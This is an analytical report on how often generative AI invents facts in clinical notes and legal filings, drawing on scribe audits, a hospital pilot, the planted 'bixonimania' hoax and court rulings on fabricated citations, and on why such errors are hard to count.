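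According to the trial's registration, Qazi and colleagues set the light by having three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rate their confidence in the recommendation and averaging the ratings. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if all three models were completely confident. If the usual accuracy were 80%, for example, ratings of 95, 90 and 40 would average 75 and make the light red, while ratings of 95, 90 and 85 would average 90 and make it orange.

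The models rated a finished text that they had not just written, so the signal came from outside the answer. It was not fully independent, because GPT-5.1 both supplied the recommendations and rated them. Averaging the ratings of several models was meant to limit the effect of any badly calibrated one.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the control group, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be negligible or large. That average covers both flawed and sound recommendations. If the whole gain came from the three flawed ones, it would be about 15 points on each.

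The physicians got both cues together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The weak results for general disclaimers suggest that the light mattered more than the fixed accuracy figure. But a light of any colour might make physicians read more carefully. A third group with randomly coloured lights would have shown whether the information in the colours made the difference.

Planted errors are also easier for this kind of alert to catch, because a good model may well know the right diagnosis and rate the flawed text poorly. When a confabulation arises naturally, models trained on much the same text as the one that wrote it may lack the same knowledge. If the six models that chose the same wrong holding in Demir's legal test had served as the panel, they might have rated it highly, and the light would then have reassured the reader.

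The benefit would also shrink where errors are rarer than in the trial. Suppose the cues add 16 points when a recommendation is flawed and subtract one point when it is sound, because a needless red or orange light sometimes leads a physician to reject good advice. If half of the recommendations are flawed, the average gain is 7.5 points, close to the trial's result. If 5% are flawed, the cues cause an average loss of about 0.15 points (0.05 × 16 − 0.95 × 1). The actual loss on sound recommendations could be zero, but a hospital would need to know it before using the lights for every patient.

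None of these experiments tested an alert on practising lawyers, although legal citations are well suited to one. A drafting tool could flag every citation it cannot find in a case-law database. The flag would not depend on any model's confidence, so it could expose an invented case that several models rated as sound. However, it would also flag some genuine cases and miss real cases that the draft misdescribes.

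## Errors and harm in deployed medical systems

American hospitals have adopted AI scribes faster than most other kinds of generative AI. The usual safeguard is the clinician, who is supposed to read and correct each draft note before signing it. Researchers have counted the errors in the drafts, but they know much less about how many remain in the signed notes.

### Three commercial scribes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C. Of the consultations, 57 were recordings of British primary care clinicians with actors as patients, 45 came from a collection of American clinic visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. Scribe A produced each note in two formats, bringing the total to 565 notes. Sebastian Fox, the lead author, works for Composo, which evaluates AI output and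 so has an interest in showing that such output needs evaluating. However, the researchers did not make any of the scribes, and they published their prompts and every error they counted.

A language model searched each note twelve times, eleven times for a known kind of error and once for anything else. It flagged 5,898 possible errors as important enough to pursue. Two models then tried to refute each one, and a third settled their disagreements. The 618 findings that survived were in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all notes. The share was 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C, but this is not a fair ranking because A received written transcripts while B and C worked from audio.

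Several searches often found the same error, so the table gives rough counts of distinct errors for the five largest groups.

| Kind of failure | Distinct errors | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medicines missing or wrong | 47 | 33 | Ibuprofen becomes nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug |
| Invented name or sex | 49 | 34 | A patient whose name is inaudible becomes "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
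| Diagnosis left out | 32 | 22 | The note gives the advice for gastroenteritis but not the diagnosis |
| Invented calendar date | 20 | 17 | "Yesterday" becomes 9 August 2026 |
| Examination that never took place | 13 | 10 | A rash discussed by telephone appears under "physical examination" |

Scribes B and C produced the false examinations. In one of the telephone consultations, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient but could not. Scribe C's note still included a physical examination section that described the rash. Fox and colleagues could not calculate a rate because they had no reliable record of which other consultations were remote.

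They also did not test whether a signing clinician would notice, but there are reasons to think many would not. The description of the rash came from the conversation, so it may match everything the clinician remembers. The error is in the heading, which presents the patient's account as something the clinician saw. An examination section is a normal part of a note, so a clinician is more likely to question its absence than its presence. A clinician who signs a batch of notes at the end of the day also has to remember which visits were telephone calls. A colleague who reads the note a month later has no such memory and may decide that the rash does not need another look.

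Other inventions are easier to spot. Few clinicians would accept Gemzar as a patient's name, or the 13.7°C that Scribe C entered as a measured temperature after a patient described taking their own temperature at home. But in a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and Scribe B recorded an allergy to aspirin. An entry showing honest ignorance would have been blank and marked "inaudible". The recorded allergy looks plausible and could lead an emergency physician to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

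In a hospital, the scribe could take the patient's name, sex and visit date from the existing record. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with a failure from 31.3% to 24.8%. The aspirin allergy would remain, because a record helps only with facts it already contains.

### How the standard changes the count

Two clinicians largely agreed with the errors the models found. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors, and a clinician from outside the team upheld all 12 in a separate sample. However, the two were also shown 13 possible errors that the models had rejected, mixed in with the others, and they judged all 13 to be real. Either the models used a very strict standard for what counted as an error, or clinicians tend to accept any suggested error as real.

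Fox and colleagues had instructed the models to reject a possible error if they could defend the note at all. They then had one of the models review the possible errors in 115 of the notes again, keeping any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. A model from another company, following the original, stricter instruction, found errors in 54.8% of the same notes. The headline figure of one note in three therefore depends on the reviewers and their instructions as well as on the scribes.

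A company that sells such software can use the same flexibility to get a lower figure. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a paper from the vendor Augnito, evaluated notes on 100 consultations. The average rate was 35.2% when a model counted everything not explicitly stated in the conversation as a hallucination, and 9.1% when reasonable medical inferences were allowed. Human annotators arrived at 10.4%. Allowing inference is partly justified. If a patient has burning stomach pain and has taken ibuprofen every day for six months, "likely peptic ulcer" is a sensible entry even if nobody said the words.

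The looser standard is risky too, because it accepts stock phrases such as "in no acute distress" if the patient's vital signs are normal, even if nobody looked at the patient. Inference can support a diagnosis, which is a conclusion, but this phrase reports an observation that a physician has to make by looking at the patient.

Notes written by people are a weak standard for comparison because they often contain errors too. In their companion study of automated checkers, Fox and colleagues had models compare 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the same consultations, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. They also cite a vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. But an error in a physician's own note may come from a lapse of memory, and a physician who wrote the note is more likely to remember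 which parts they were unsure of than someone who signs a scribe's draft and has no memory of writing it.

### A hospital pilot

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 volunteer physicians used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes in July and August. The physicians reviewed 356 of the drafts for errors, typically about four hours after the visit, and could compare them with what they remembered.

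Omissions affected 18% of the reviewed notes. Hallucinations, defined as made-up material that nobody had discussed, affected 11.5%. In another 9.3%, the scribe had misattributed something said during the visit or included it by mistake. The physicians rated the harm each error could do if uncorrected, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

| Severity | Notes with omissions | Notes with hallucinations | Notes with wrong inclusions |
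|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 12 | 14 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 64 | 41 | 33 |

Hallucinations were less common than omissions but tended to be worse. Physicians rated 9 of the 41 hallucinations level 4 or 5, compared with 7 of the 64 omissions. Level 4 errors included a false statement that a patient had diabetes and an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not planned. In a level 5 error, one note wrongly told a patient to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug.

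These totals seem to leave out some invented content. One scribe note included advice on substance abuse that the physician had never given, and the physician rated it 0. The published counts combine ratings of 0 with notes that raised no concerns, so invented content that seemed harmless would not be among the 41.

A more serious limitation is that physicians could report only the errors they noticed, because nobody compared the notes with recordings. A physician who read "denies chest pain" and wrongly remembered asking about it would have reported no problem. The volunteers were also early adopters, and most reviewed fewer than the 20 notes requested. They reported omissions in 18% of notes, close to the 15.4% in the scribe census, but the studies' methods were so different that this may be a coincidence.

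The vendor supplied editing figures for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. The 68% of reviewed notes with no reported problem may have needed no changes, so light editing does not by itself indicate carelessness. But individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words, which suggests that some physicians scrutinize, or at least rewrite, the software's notes much more than others.

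If the reviewed notes were typical, about 870 of the 7,545 drafts contained a hallucination that a physician would notice if asked to look, and about 190 contained one rated 4 or 5. The pilot does not show how many of these hallucinations the physicians removed in ordinary use, without being asked to look.

### How an entry spreads through the record

A signed note becomes source material for later notes. This happened before AI, because clinicians copy text from one note to the next. Fox and colleagues cite research that found 54% to 78% duplication across successive hospital notes. Software that summarises the record also carries old entries forward, and it can make them look like fresh conclusions.

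Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested this route with the records of 300 hospital admissions that predated language models. They had one model rewrite a passage in each record and add a diagnosis that appeared nowhere else, worded as an unresolved possibility. A second model then summarised the hospital stay twice, once from the altered record and once from a version with the same rewrite minus the added diagnosis.

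The added diagnosis appeared in 24.6% of the main model's summaries when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was unrelated, though the difference could be due to chance. Rates for five other models ranged from about 3% to 31%. The standard measures of summary quality did not detect the additions.

The models nearly always kept the hedge on the added diagnosis, and at most 0.6% of the summaries presented it as confirmed. But a reader would assume that a clinician had considered the hedged diagnosis, and none had. Gurgenci, a clinician, reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported by the record. Seven of those 14 had passed into the summary, and he thought five of the seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

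Liu and colleagues distinguish such unsupported possibilities from fabrications, which they did not test. A false examination finding might spread more readily because its wording gives no reason for doubt, or a summary might omit it as routine. The experiment also covers only one step. In a real record, a second summary may draw on the first, and a reader who finds the same diagnosis in both may mistake them for two independent opinions.

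The researchers also inserted AI summaries of earlier notes into the record without deliberate errors. When these summaries made up half of the text, the final summary scored about 0.4 to 0.5 points lower for accuracy on a five-point scale than when copied human text or standard filler took up the same space. Rewording copied human notes with AI had no such effect, so the drop came from the content of the AI summaries, not their style. The drop was modest, about half as large as the variation between runs of the model.

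### What professionals say they have noticed

From September to December 2024, researchers surveyed 75 people online about hallucinations in medical and scientific work, and 70 completed the survey. Only 23 of the 75 were physicians, although the published summary calls the respondents clinicians. Another 29 were medical researchers and 15 were data scientists or analysts.

According to the summary, 91.8% of respondents had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought these could harm patients. The detailed results mention only 37 people who had encountered them. The question used a five-point scale from "never" to "frequently", so the 91.8% may include everyone who did not answer "never", and the 37 may be only those who encountered hallucinations often.

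The most common response to a hallucination was to check it against an outside source, which 51 people (85%) said they had done. Twelve said they had consulted a colleague or expert. These answers describe what people did after encountering a hallucination, not what first made them suspicious.

The survey probably overstates how well professionals notice hallucinations. Forty of the 75 respondents used AI tools every day, so they had many chances to catch one, and a respondent who caught one but missed many others still counts as having encountered them. People who have had trouble with hallucinations may also have been more willing to answer the survey's 31 questions about AI.

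The kinds of work people mentioned support the same conclusion. Respondents mentioned hallucinations in literature reviews 38 times and in summaries of patient records only four times. Few respondents may have used AI for patient records, but an invented symptom is also harder to detect than an invented reference, so fewer people would know they had seen one.

### A disease that did not exist

In March 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, began posting online about bixonimania, an eyelid condition she had made up. According to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*, the first of two fake papers appeared on 26 April on a preprint server, which publishes studies before peer review. The second followed several weeks later. Both papers blamed blue light from screens for discoloured eyelids.

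The papers contained clues that a careful human reader would have caught. Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI* recounts that the author worked at a university that does not exist, and that the acknowledgements thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy for her work aboard the USS Enterprise. The funding came from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation. The disease's name was also a clue, since "mania" is a psychiatric term and no real eye condition would carry it.

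Chatbots soon described the disease as real. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it intriguing and relatively rare, and Google's Gemini advised users to see an ophthalmologist. Perplexity, a search tool built on language models, gave its prevalence as one in 90,000 people. ChatGPT suggested it as a possible diagnosis to people who described matching symptoms. Developers take months to train a new model, so these systems had probably found the material through web search.

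Most of these errors were, strictly speaking, sincere mistakes rather than confabulations, because the chatbots repeated a false source. Perplexity's figure of one in 90,000 would also be a sincere mistake if it came from one of the planted texts, but otherwise it would be a confabulation. The test by Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai is a clearer case of confabulation, because their fabricated diseases appeared only in the prompt and the models supplied the details themselves. A patient could not have told the difference, since in both cases the reply uses the language of a medical reference work to describe a nonexistent disease.

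Researchers also repeated the invention. Their peer-reviewed paper cited one of the fake studies and described bixonimania as an emerging form of periorbital melanosis, a darkening of the skin around the eyes. Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real* identifies the journal as *Cureus*. The journal retracted the paper only after a *Nature* reporter contacted it. Like the lawyers who filed invented cases, the people who wrote and reviewed the paper probably relied on a citation without reading the source, since the fake study mentions Starfleet Academy.

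Later answers were better, though not consistently. In spring 2026, Perplexity still described bixonimania as an emerging disease, while ChatGPT described it as probably made up or a fringe idea. About a month after *Nature* published the story, the Hindustan Times columnist asked ChatGPT, which answered that it did not recognise the word as a standard medical term and that it might be a typing error or a joke. This is close to honest ignorance, but many news reports had covered the hoax by then, so the reply is weak evidence of how the same model would treat an invented disease that nobody had exposed.

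### From error to injury

*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article for nurses, reports that the patient-safety organisation ECRI named the misuse of chatbots the top health technology hazard of 2026. The ranking is a judgement about risk, not a count of injuries.

To show that a confabulation injured a patient, an investigator would have to establish that a model invented a statement, that somebody relied on it, that the patient's care changed as a result, and that the patient fared worse than they would have with a correct answer or an admission of ignorance. The scribe census establishes only that the products invented statements, because it involved no real patients. The California pilot involved real patients, but its severity ratings describe what might have happened if nobody had corrected the draft, and each rating came from a physician who had just spotted the error.

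The evidence on drafted messages is also hypothetical. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites a simulation in which about 7% of GPT-4's draft replies to fictional cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death. Bixonimania did reach real chatbots, but the experiment tested those systems and did not follow what happened to anyone who received the diagnosis.

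A chatbot's advice can lead to injury even when it contains no invented facts. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* says that relying on chatbots for medical advice can in rare cases lead to death, but such a death could involve either an invented fact or bad advice based on true ones. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, the advice to lie down in a dark room, a real remedy for migraine, was dangerous for a user with the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage. A warning about invented facts would not have helped that user, because the chatbot needed to recognise an emergency.

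Harm from confabulation is also likely to be undercounted. In court, the opposing party has a reason to look for mistakes in a filing, while the next person to read a clinical note usually wants to rely on it. The patient might notice an error, but only if they read the note and understand the medical terms. Even an error that is caught can go unrecorded, because a physician who sees a false line in a draft can delete it and sign the note.

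When nobody catches an invented statement, the medical record looks normal. Suppose a patient has a heart attack a week after a visit whose note contains an invented "denies chest pain". An investigator would read that the physician asked about chest pain and the patient reported none, and would probably conclude that the pain began after the visit or that the patient failed to mention it. Only a recording could show that the exchange never took place, and without one the investigator would have no reason to suspect the software.

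The case of bixonimania, a fabricated disease that chatbots repeated, became public because the person who had planted it knew what to look for. If a model had made up the name itself, there would have been no author to come forward. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, dates from April 2026, two years after the chatbots first repeated the claim.

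A hospital could measure the problem directly if it kept the recording, the scribe's draft and the signed note for a random sample of visits. Comparing the draft with the recording would show what the scribe invented, and comparing the draft with the signed note would show how much of that the physician removed. Taylor and colleagues propose a less laborious method, which is to track how many notes physicians edit heavily and how many they leave unedited. This could identify a physician who has stopped reading the drafts, but it would miss a false "denies chest pain" in a note that the physician had otherwise corrected carefully.

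## Fabricated citations in court records

A judge who finds an invented case often says so in a public ruling. Court rulings therefore provide far more information than hospital records about how people discover fabrications, but they leave out the fabrications that nobody discovered.

### Counting the rulings

The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps the best-known list of these rulings, *AI Hallucination Cases*. He includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by generative AI. Most entries involve fake citations, but others involve false quotations or misdescribed cases. He makes an exception for some decisions in which one side alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it. He does not try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

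By 10 October 2026, the list had reached 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Many entries record only a warning. Vaquill counted the American entries that involve lawyers and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to 12 October.

In May 2026 Charlotin told Scientific American that new decisions had levelled off at about 350 to 400 a quarter, after seeming to grow exponentially the previous autumn. The growth of his list is broadly consistent with this levelling off. The list had 712 entries in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,455 on 17 May 2026. It grew by about 5.3 entries a day between those dates and by about 5.0 a day from then until October. Both rates come to over 450 a quarter, somewhat more than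 his figure, perhaps because he also adds older decisions when he learns of them.

The number of fabrications could still be growing even if the flow of rulings is steady. Judges may write less about a problem that no longer surprises them, and Charlotin's list depends on how much time he can give it. He told Bloomberg Government that the work was starting to feel like too much.

Other lists give lower totals. The research services Westlaw and Lexis put a warning above rulings that discuss suspected AI fabrications. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compares the number of these warnings with Charlotin's American total in early June 2026.

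| List | Federal cases | State cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The lists use different criteria, which may explain part of the gap. The gap is much wider for state courts than for federal ones, so the services may be missing more state rulings. Britain has a similar gap. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October, while Charlotin had 59 British cases in June.

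### Who gets caught

People representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries, or 59%, and lawyers for 587. The difference does not show that self-represented people are more careless, because nobody knows how many filings each group writes with AI. Judges and opponents may also check a filing more closely if its author has no legal training.

Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined the lawyers in 114 American cases from June 2023 to early October 2025. The cases involved 129 law firms and government offices. Half of these were solo practices, and 39.5% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's lawyers filed the false material in 56% of the cases and the defendant's lawyers in 31%. The remaining cases were in areas such as bankruptcy and family law.

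Small and solo practices account for 90% of the cases, but as Pfefferkorn notes, they also dominate the American legal profession. Finding out whether they make these errors more often than large firms would require comparing their share of the cases with their share of all court filings. They may well err more often, since a solo lawyer has no colleague to read a draft. Plaintiffs' lawyers might be overrepresented partly because their clients often sue companies and cities, which can afford to have someone look up every citation.

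Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and one family lawyer appeared in four within 30 days. Some may not have learned from being caught, but opponents and judges also check a lawyer's filings more closely after the first case.

Large firms make these errors too. Pfefferkorn's sample included two firms with more than 1,000 lawyers each. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a federal judge in April 2026 for about three dozen errors. Several were invented passages attributed to real cases, and the firm described some of the others as clerical.

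Products made for lawyers also appear in the rulings. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026 by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from Westlaw. The court warned that errors remain a risk even with tools from trusted legal technology companies. Only 117 of the 587 American lawyer entries name a tool. By Vaquill's count, about 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers.

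Such figures do not show that specialised tools are more reliable, because ChatGPT could lead the list simply by having more users. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, suggests that they do.

### How opponents and judges found the fabrications

On 20 June 2025 Steven Feldman, a lawyer in New York, filed a brief asking a federal court to dismiss a trademark case against his client, Affable Avenue. Two days later Joel MacMull emailed him a list of false citations in the brief. MacMull represented another defendant who also wanted the case dismissed, so he had no obvious reason to attack the brief. He told Feldman that professional ethics would oblige him to report the errors unless Feldman withdrew the brief, and he wrote to the judge on 26 June.

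In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Failla found that 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. Others were real but did not contain the words Feldman had quoted from them. MacMull had also noticed that the brief had two largely identical introductions, which he took as a sign of language model use.

Judge Failla ordered Feldman to explain himself, and he replied with a letter comparing himself to the scribes of Ashurbanipal, an ancient Assyrian king. Three days later he filed another letter, whose first paragraph was a single nine-line sentence full of mistakes. The contrast in writing led Failla to examine both letters more closely. The first contained a quotation attributed to *Mata v. Avianca* that does not appear in that ruling. A Google search traced it to a law firm's article about the case.

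As with the "telltale signs" in the Livevideo case, style gave the judge a reason to search, and the search found the error. The clue was a change in style between two letters from the same person, which someone reading only one letter could not have seen. Failla also already suspected Feldman of using AI.

In August Feldman filed another brief that cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C., LLC*, supposedly a federal case from Washington. The real *Himmelstein* is a New York decision, which his opponents had cited correctly in the brief he was answering. MacMull reported the error within days. Failla remarked that any reasonable lawyer should hesitate to cite a federal case from Washington on a point of New York law. An expert can notice that kind of clue without a search, but Feldman missed it despite his expertise.

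Feldman testified that he had run his first brief through AI programs three times before filing it, and admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself. Failla did not believe much of his account. Even if it was true, the brief contained 14 invented cases after three rounds of automated review, and one lawyer who looked up the citations identified nearly all of the invented ones within two days.

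Fabricated citations took much longer to discover in an Ohio case. On 4 May 2025 Arleesha Wilson, a lawyer suing the city of Cleveland, filed a brief that cited four invented cases. Nearly five months later, the court ordered her to produce copies. WVXU's *Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends lawyer for citing fake cases* credits the city with pointing out the invented cases, but *Safe Choice, LLC v. City of Cleveland* (Barker, 2025), which is better evidence, attributes the order to the court's own failure to find them with standard research tools. Wilson sent the court 1,395 pages of case law that included none of the four. At a hearing in October she conceded that she could not find them.

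By then Barker had also examined the real cases in the brief and found that Wilson had misdescribed seven. A word search was enough to expose some of these errors. Wilson had cited one decision for a rule about conspiracies, though it does not contain the word "conspiracy", and another for a rule about punitive damages, though it does not contain "punitive". Other errors took more reading to find. *Jackson v. City of Cleveland* discusses when a city is liable for what its employees do, but under different legal theories from the one Wilson was arguing.

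The Ohio Supreme Court suspended Wilson indefinitely on 24 November 2026, both for neglecting clients and for the false citations (Connolly, 2026, *Ohio Lawyer Suspended Amid Fake AI Cites, Unpaid $647K*). According to WVXU, the justices also found that she had attributed fabricated quotations to five real cases.

Catching an error before filing does not always help. In a Louisiana injury case, a law clerk noticed invented quotations in the first draft of a motion. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. then found seven quotations that were either missing from the cited rulings or misrepresented them. The lawyer had a much more specific warning than general advice about AI, because the clerk had found errors in this very draft, yet he trusted the same program to fix them.

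### Judges who believed or signed false authorities

*Lacey v. State Farm* shows that invented authorities can convince an experienced reader. In 2025 Michael Wilner, a former federal magistrate judge, was serving as a special master, appointed to handle a dispute over evidence in the case. He read a brief from two law firms and, as the ABA Journal quotes him, "was persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the authorities in it. When he looked them up to learn more, he found that they did not exist.

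Wilner searched for the cases because they interested him, and he gives no hint that anything seemed wrong. He wrote that he almost included them in a judicial order, and an equally persuaded judge with less time might have included them. The lawyers who signed the brief may have been misled in much the same way, since a colleague had sent them an outline without mentioning that he had prepared it partly with CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini.

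American trial judges sometimes sign an order that one side has drafted, so a fabrication in the draft can become part of a ruling. This happened in two Georgia cases. In one, *Shahid v. Esaam*, a woman asked a court to reopen her divorce because her husband had published a notice of the proceedings instead of making a proper effort to find her. The trial judge refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer, who appears to have drafted the order, had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing.

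The woman pointed out the false cases when she appealed. The husband's lawyer ignored the point and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the appeals court vacated the order and sent the case back for a new hearing. The court could only speculate that AI had produced the false citations, but it noted that their number was typical of a general-purpose chatbot.

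In the other Georgia case, a murder appeal, Hannah Payne was serving a life sentence plus 13 years and wanted a new trial. Deborah Leslie, a prosecutor, used AI to draft a proposed order denying the request, and the trial judge adopted much of it in 2025. The Georgia Supreme Court's *Payne v. State* (2026) counts nine citations in the order that were invented or did not support the point made.

Chief Justice Nels Peterson raised the false cases at the hearing in March 2026. Payne's lawyer, Andrew Fleischman, had strong reason to check the prosecution's citations because his client faced life in prison, but he told the justices that he had not noticed the false cases, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court* (2026). The prosecutor and the trial judge had also failed to catch them, although any of the three could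 have found the invented ones with a search.

Federal judges have also issued faulty rulings. Bloomberg Government reports that Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, criticised two judges over AI errors in 2025.

For a few days in June 2023, even searching a legal database could have misled a reader. Judge Castel had attached the invented *Varghese* case to his *Mata* ruling as a warning, and according to UNC Law Library, both Westlaw and Lexis imported it as text, with links to other invented cases. The two services soon replaced the text with an image. Both now leave such citations unlinked, but each has occasionally linked an invented citation to the real case at the same volume and page. By June 2026, only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in a ruling that disciplined a lawyer.

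### Costs to clients, opponents and courts

Feldman's client, Affable, received the heaviest penalty in these cases. In February 2026 Judge Failla struck out Affable's papers and entered a default judgment against it, so the company lost without a decision on its defence. She will set the damages later. Failla based the penalty on Feldman's repeated false filings and evasive answers, and reasoned that clients are bound by what their lawyers do.

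In both Georgia cases, the false citations came from the women's opponents. The woman in *Shahid* asked the court in October 2023 to reopen her divorce, and 20 months later she won only the right to a new hearing. Payne's request for a new trial also went back to the trial judge, and her lawyer complained that the prosecution's misconduct was delaying her appeal.

Self-represented people can also lose their cases. Charlotin lists one whose filing included two invented cases. In June 2023, a Maine court dismissed that person's complaint and ordered them to pay the other side's legal costs. Charlotin's entry does not show whether the complaint would have survived with genuine cases.

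Fabrications do not always decide a case. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win because they are right about the law, and Edwards granted part of the Louisiana motion despite its seven bad quotations.

Opposing parties pay to investigate cited cases that do not exist, and some have recovered the cost. In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their false citations. In *Lacey*, the two law firms had to pay $31,100, according to Legal Newsline. Judge Failla also allowed MacMull to apply for his fees.

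Fabricated citations take up time that courts would otherwise spend on the dispute itself. According to Court TV's *Payne appeal sent back to trial court as justices sanction prosecutor*, Justice Benjamin Land wrote in *Payne* that the false citations had "sidetracked" the court from the appeal. A federal judge in Laredo, Texas, dealt with a brief in which the only genuine case was one the opposing lawyer had supplied. She complained that her court, one of the busiest in the country, had few resources for finding AI errors. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court changed its rules to require people who file documents to verify that their authorities exist and that they have cited them accurately.

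The usual penalty for lawyers is modest. Vaquill found a monetary penalty above $1 in 158 of the 587 entries for American lawyers, with a median of $3,000. The highest was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where the lawyers had deleted the fake cases from a filing but left in the statements of law those cases were supposed to support. The court called this a cover-up. Vaquill also found 116 entries that record a professional sanction, such as a suspension, some of which may overlap with the 158.

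These sums are a poor measure of harm. They mix fines with legal fees, and courts adjust them for how honestly the lawyer behaved afterwards. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit imposed $2,500 and wrote that a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have paid less. The lawyer in *Shahid* also paid $2,500, but only because Georgia law did not allow the appeals court to impose more.

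### Why the record gives no catch rate

A fabrication appears on Charlotin's list only if someone notices it, the court mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin learns of that decision. UNC Law Library concludes that the known cases are only those in which someone got caught and a court reported it.

Courts could publish the same number of rulings on invented citations whether such citations are rare and usually caught or common and usually missed. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 briefs with invented citations in a year, and opponents and judges catch 90% of them. If every catch leads to a ruling, the record will contain 900 rulings. It will also contain 900 if lawyers file 9,000 such briefs and they catch only 10%, but they will have missed 8,100 briefs instead of 100.

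The number of entries for American lawyers on the list rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025. More lawyers were using AI, but after two years of publicity more opponents and judges also knew to look for invented cases. Nobody can separate the two effects without knowing how many fabrications went unnoticed each year.

The list probably also overrepresents invented cases, because a quick search exposes them but not misrepresented ones. When the list held about 1,800 entries, Blaze News counted roughly 1,500 instances of invented case law, 750 of misrepresented cases and 500 of false quotations. The two-to-one ratio of invented to misrepresented cases is therefore not a reliable measure of how often models make each error.

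Wilson's brief contained more misdescribed cases than invented ones, but the court's first order concerned only the four cases it could not find. The inquiry that followed uncovered the seven misdescribed cases. If the brief had cited only real cases, no search would have failed, and the court might never have examined them so closely.

In *Payne*, a state's highest court did not find every error, even though it looked closely. After the justices identified nine bad citations, Leslie, the prosecutor, reviewed her own work and reported 12 more errors. These counts don't measure the share of errors the justices caught, because the nine were in the trial court's order and some of the 12 may have been in briefs that the justices had less reason to check. The 12 became known only because the court had already caught her and demanded an explanation.

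The rulings establish that people often file documents without removing the fabrications in them. In most cases it is unclear whether the author read the false citation and believed it or never looked at it, and the lawyers' explanations are unreliable for the reasons given earlier. Wilner's account is valuable because he had nothing to excuse when he wrote that invented cases had persuaded him.

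The court records also show that looking up a citation exposes invented cases. MacMull, Barker and Wilner all discovered them this way. Charlotin explains that no lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to tell whether one exists is to check. Selection matters little here, because a reader who searches a sound database for an invented case will not find it. It matters more for misdescribed cases, because a reader could open the case, skim it and miss the error, and no ruling would record that.

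It is less clear why people first searched for the cases. Wilner was curious, and Failla noticed a change in style. In most rulings, courts explain how they confirmed that a case was fabricated but give less attention to why anyone doubted it. Odd wording may therefore have prompted more searches than the record suggests.

To measure a catch rate, researchers would have to draw finished cases at random and check every citation in them, whether or not anyone had complained. If they found 100 invented citations, and opponents or judges had objected to 60 at the time, the catch rate would be 60%. Software could flag citations to cases that appear not to exist, and a person could weed out the false alarms, but someone would also have to read the real cases to check whether the briefs describe them correctly. The audit would also find human errors, like those Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found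 in briefs written before chatbots.
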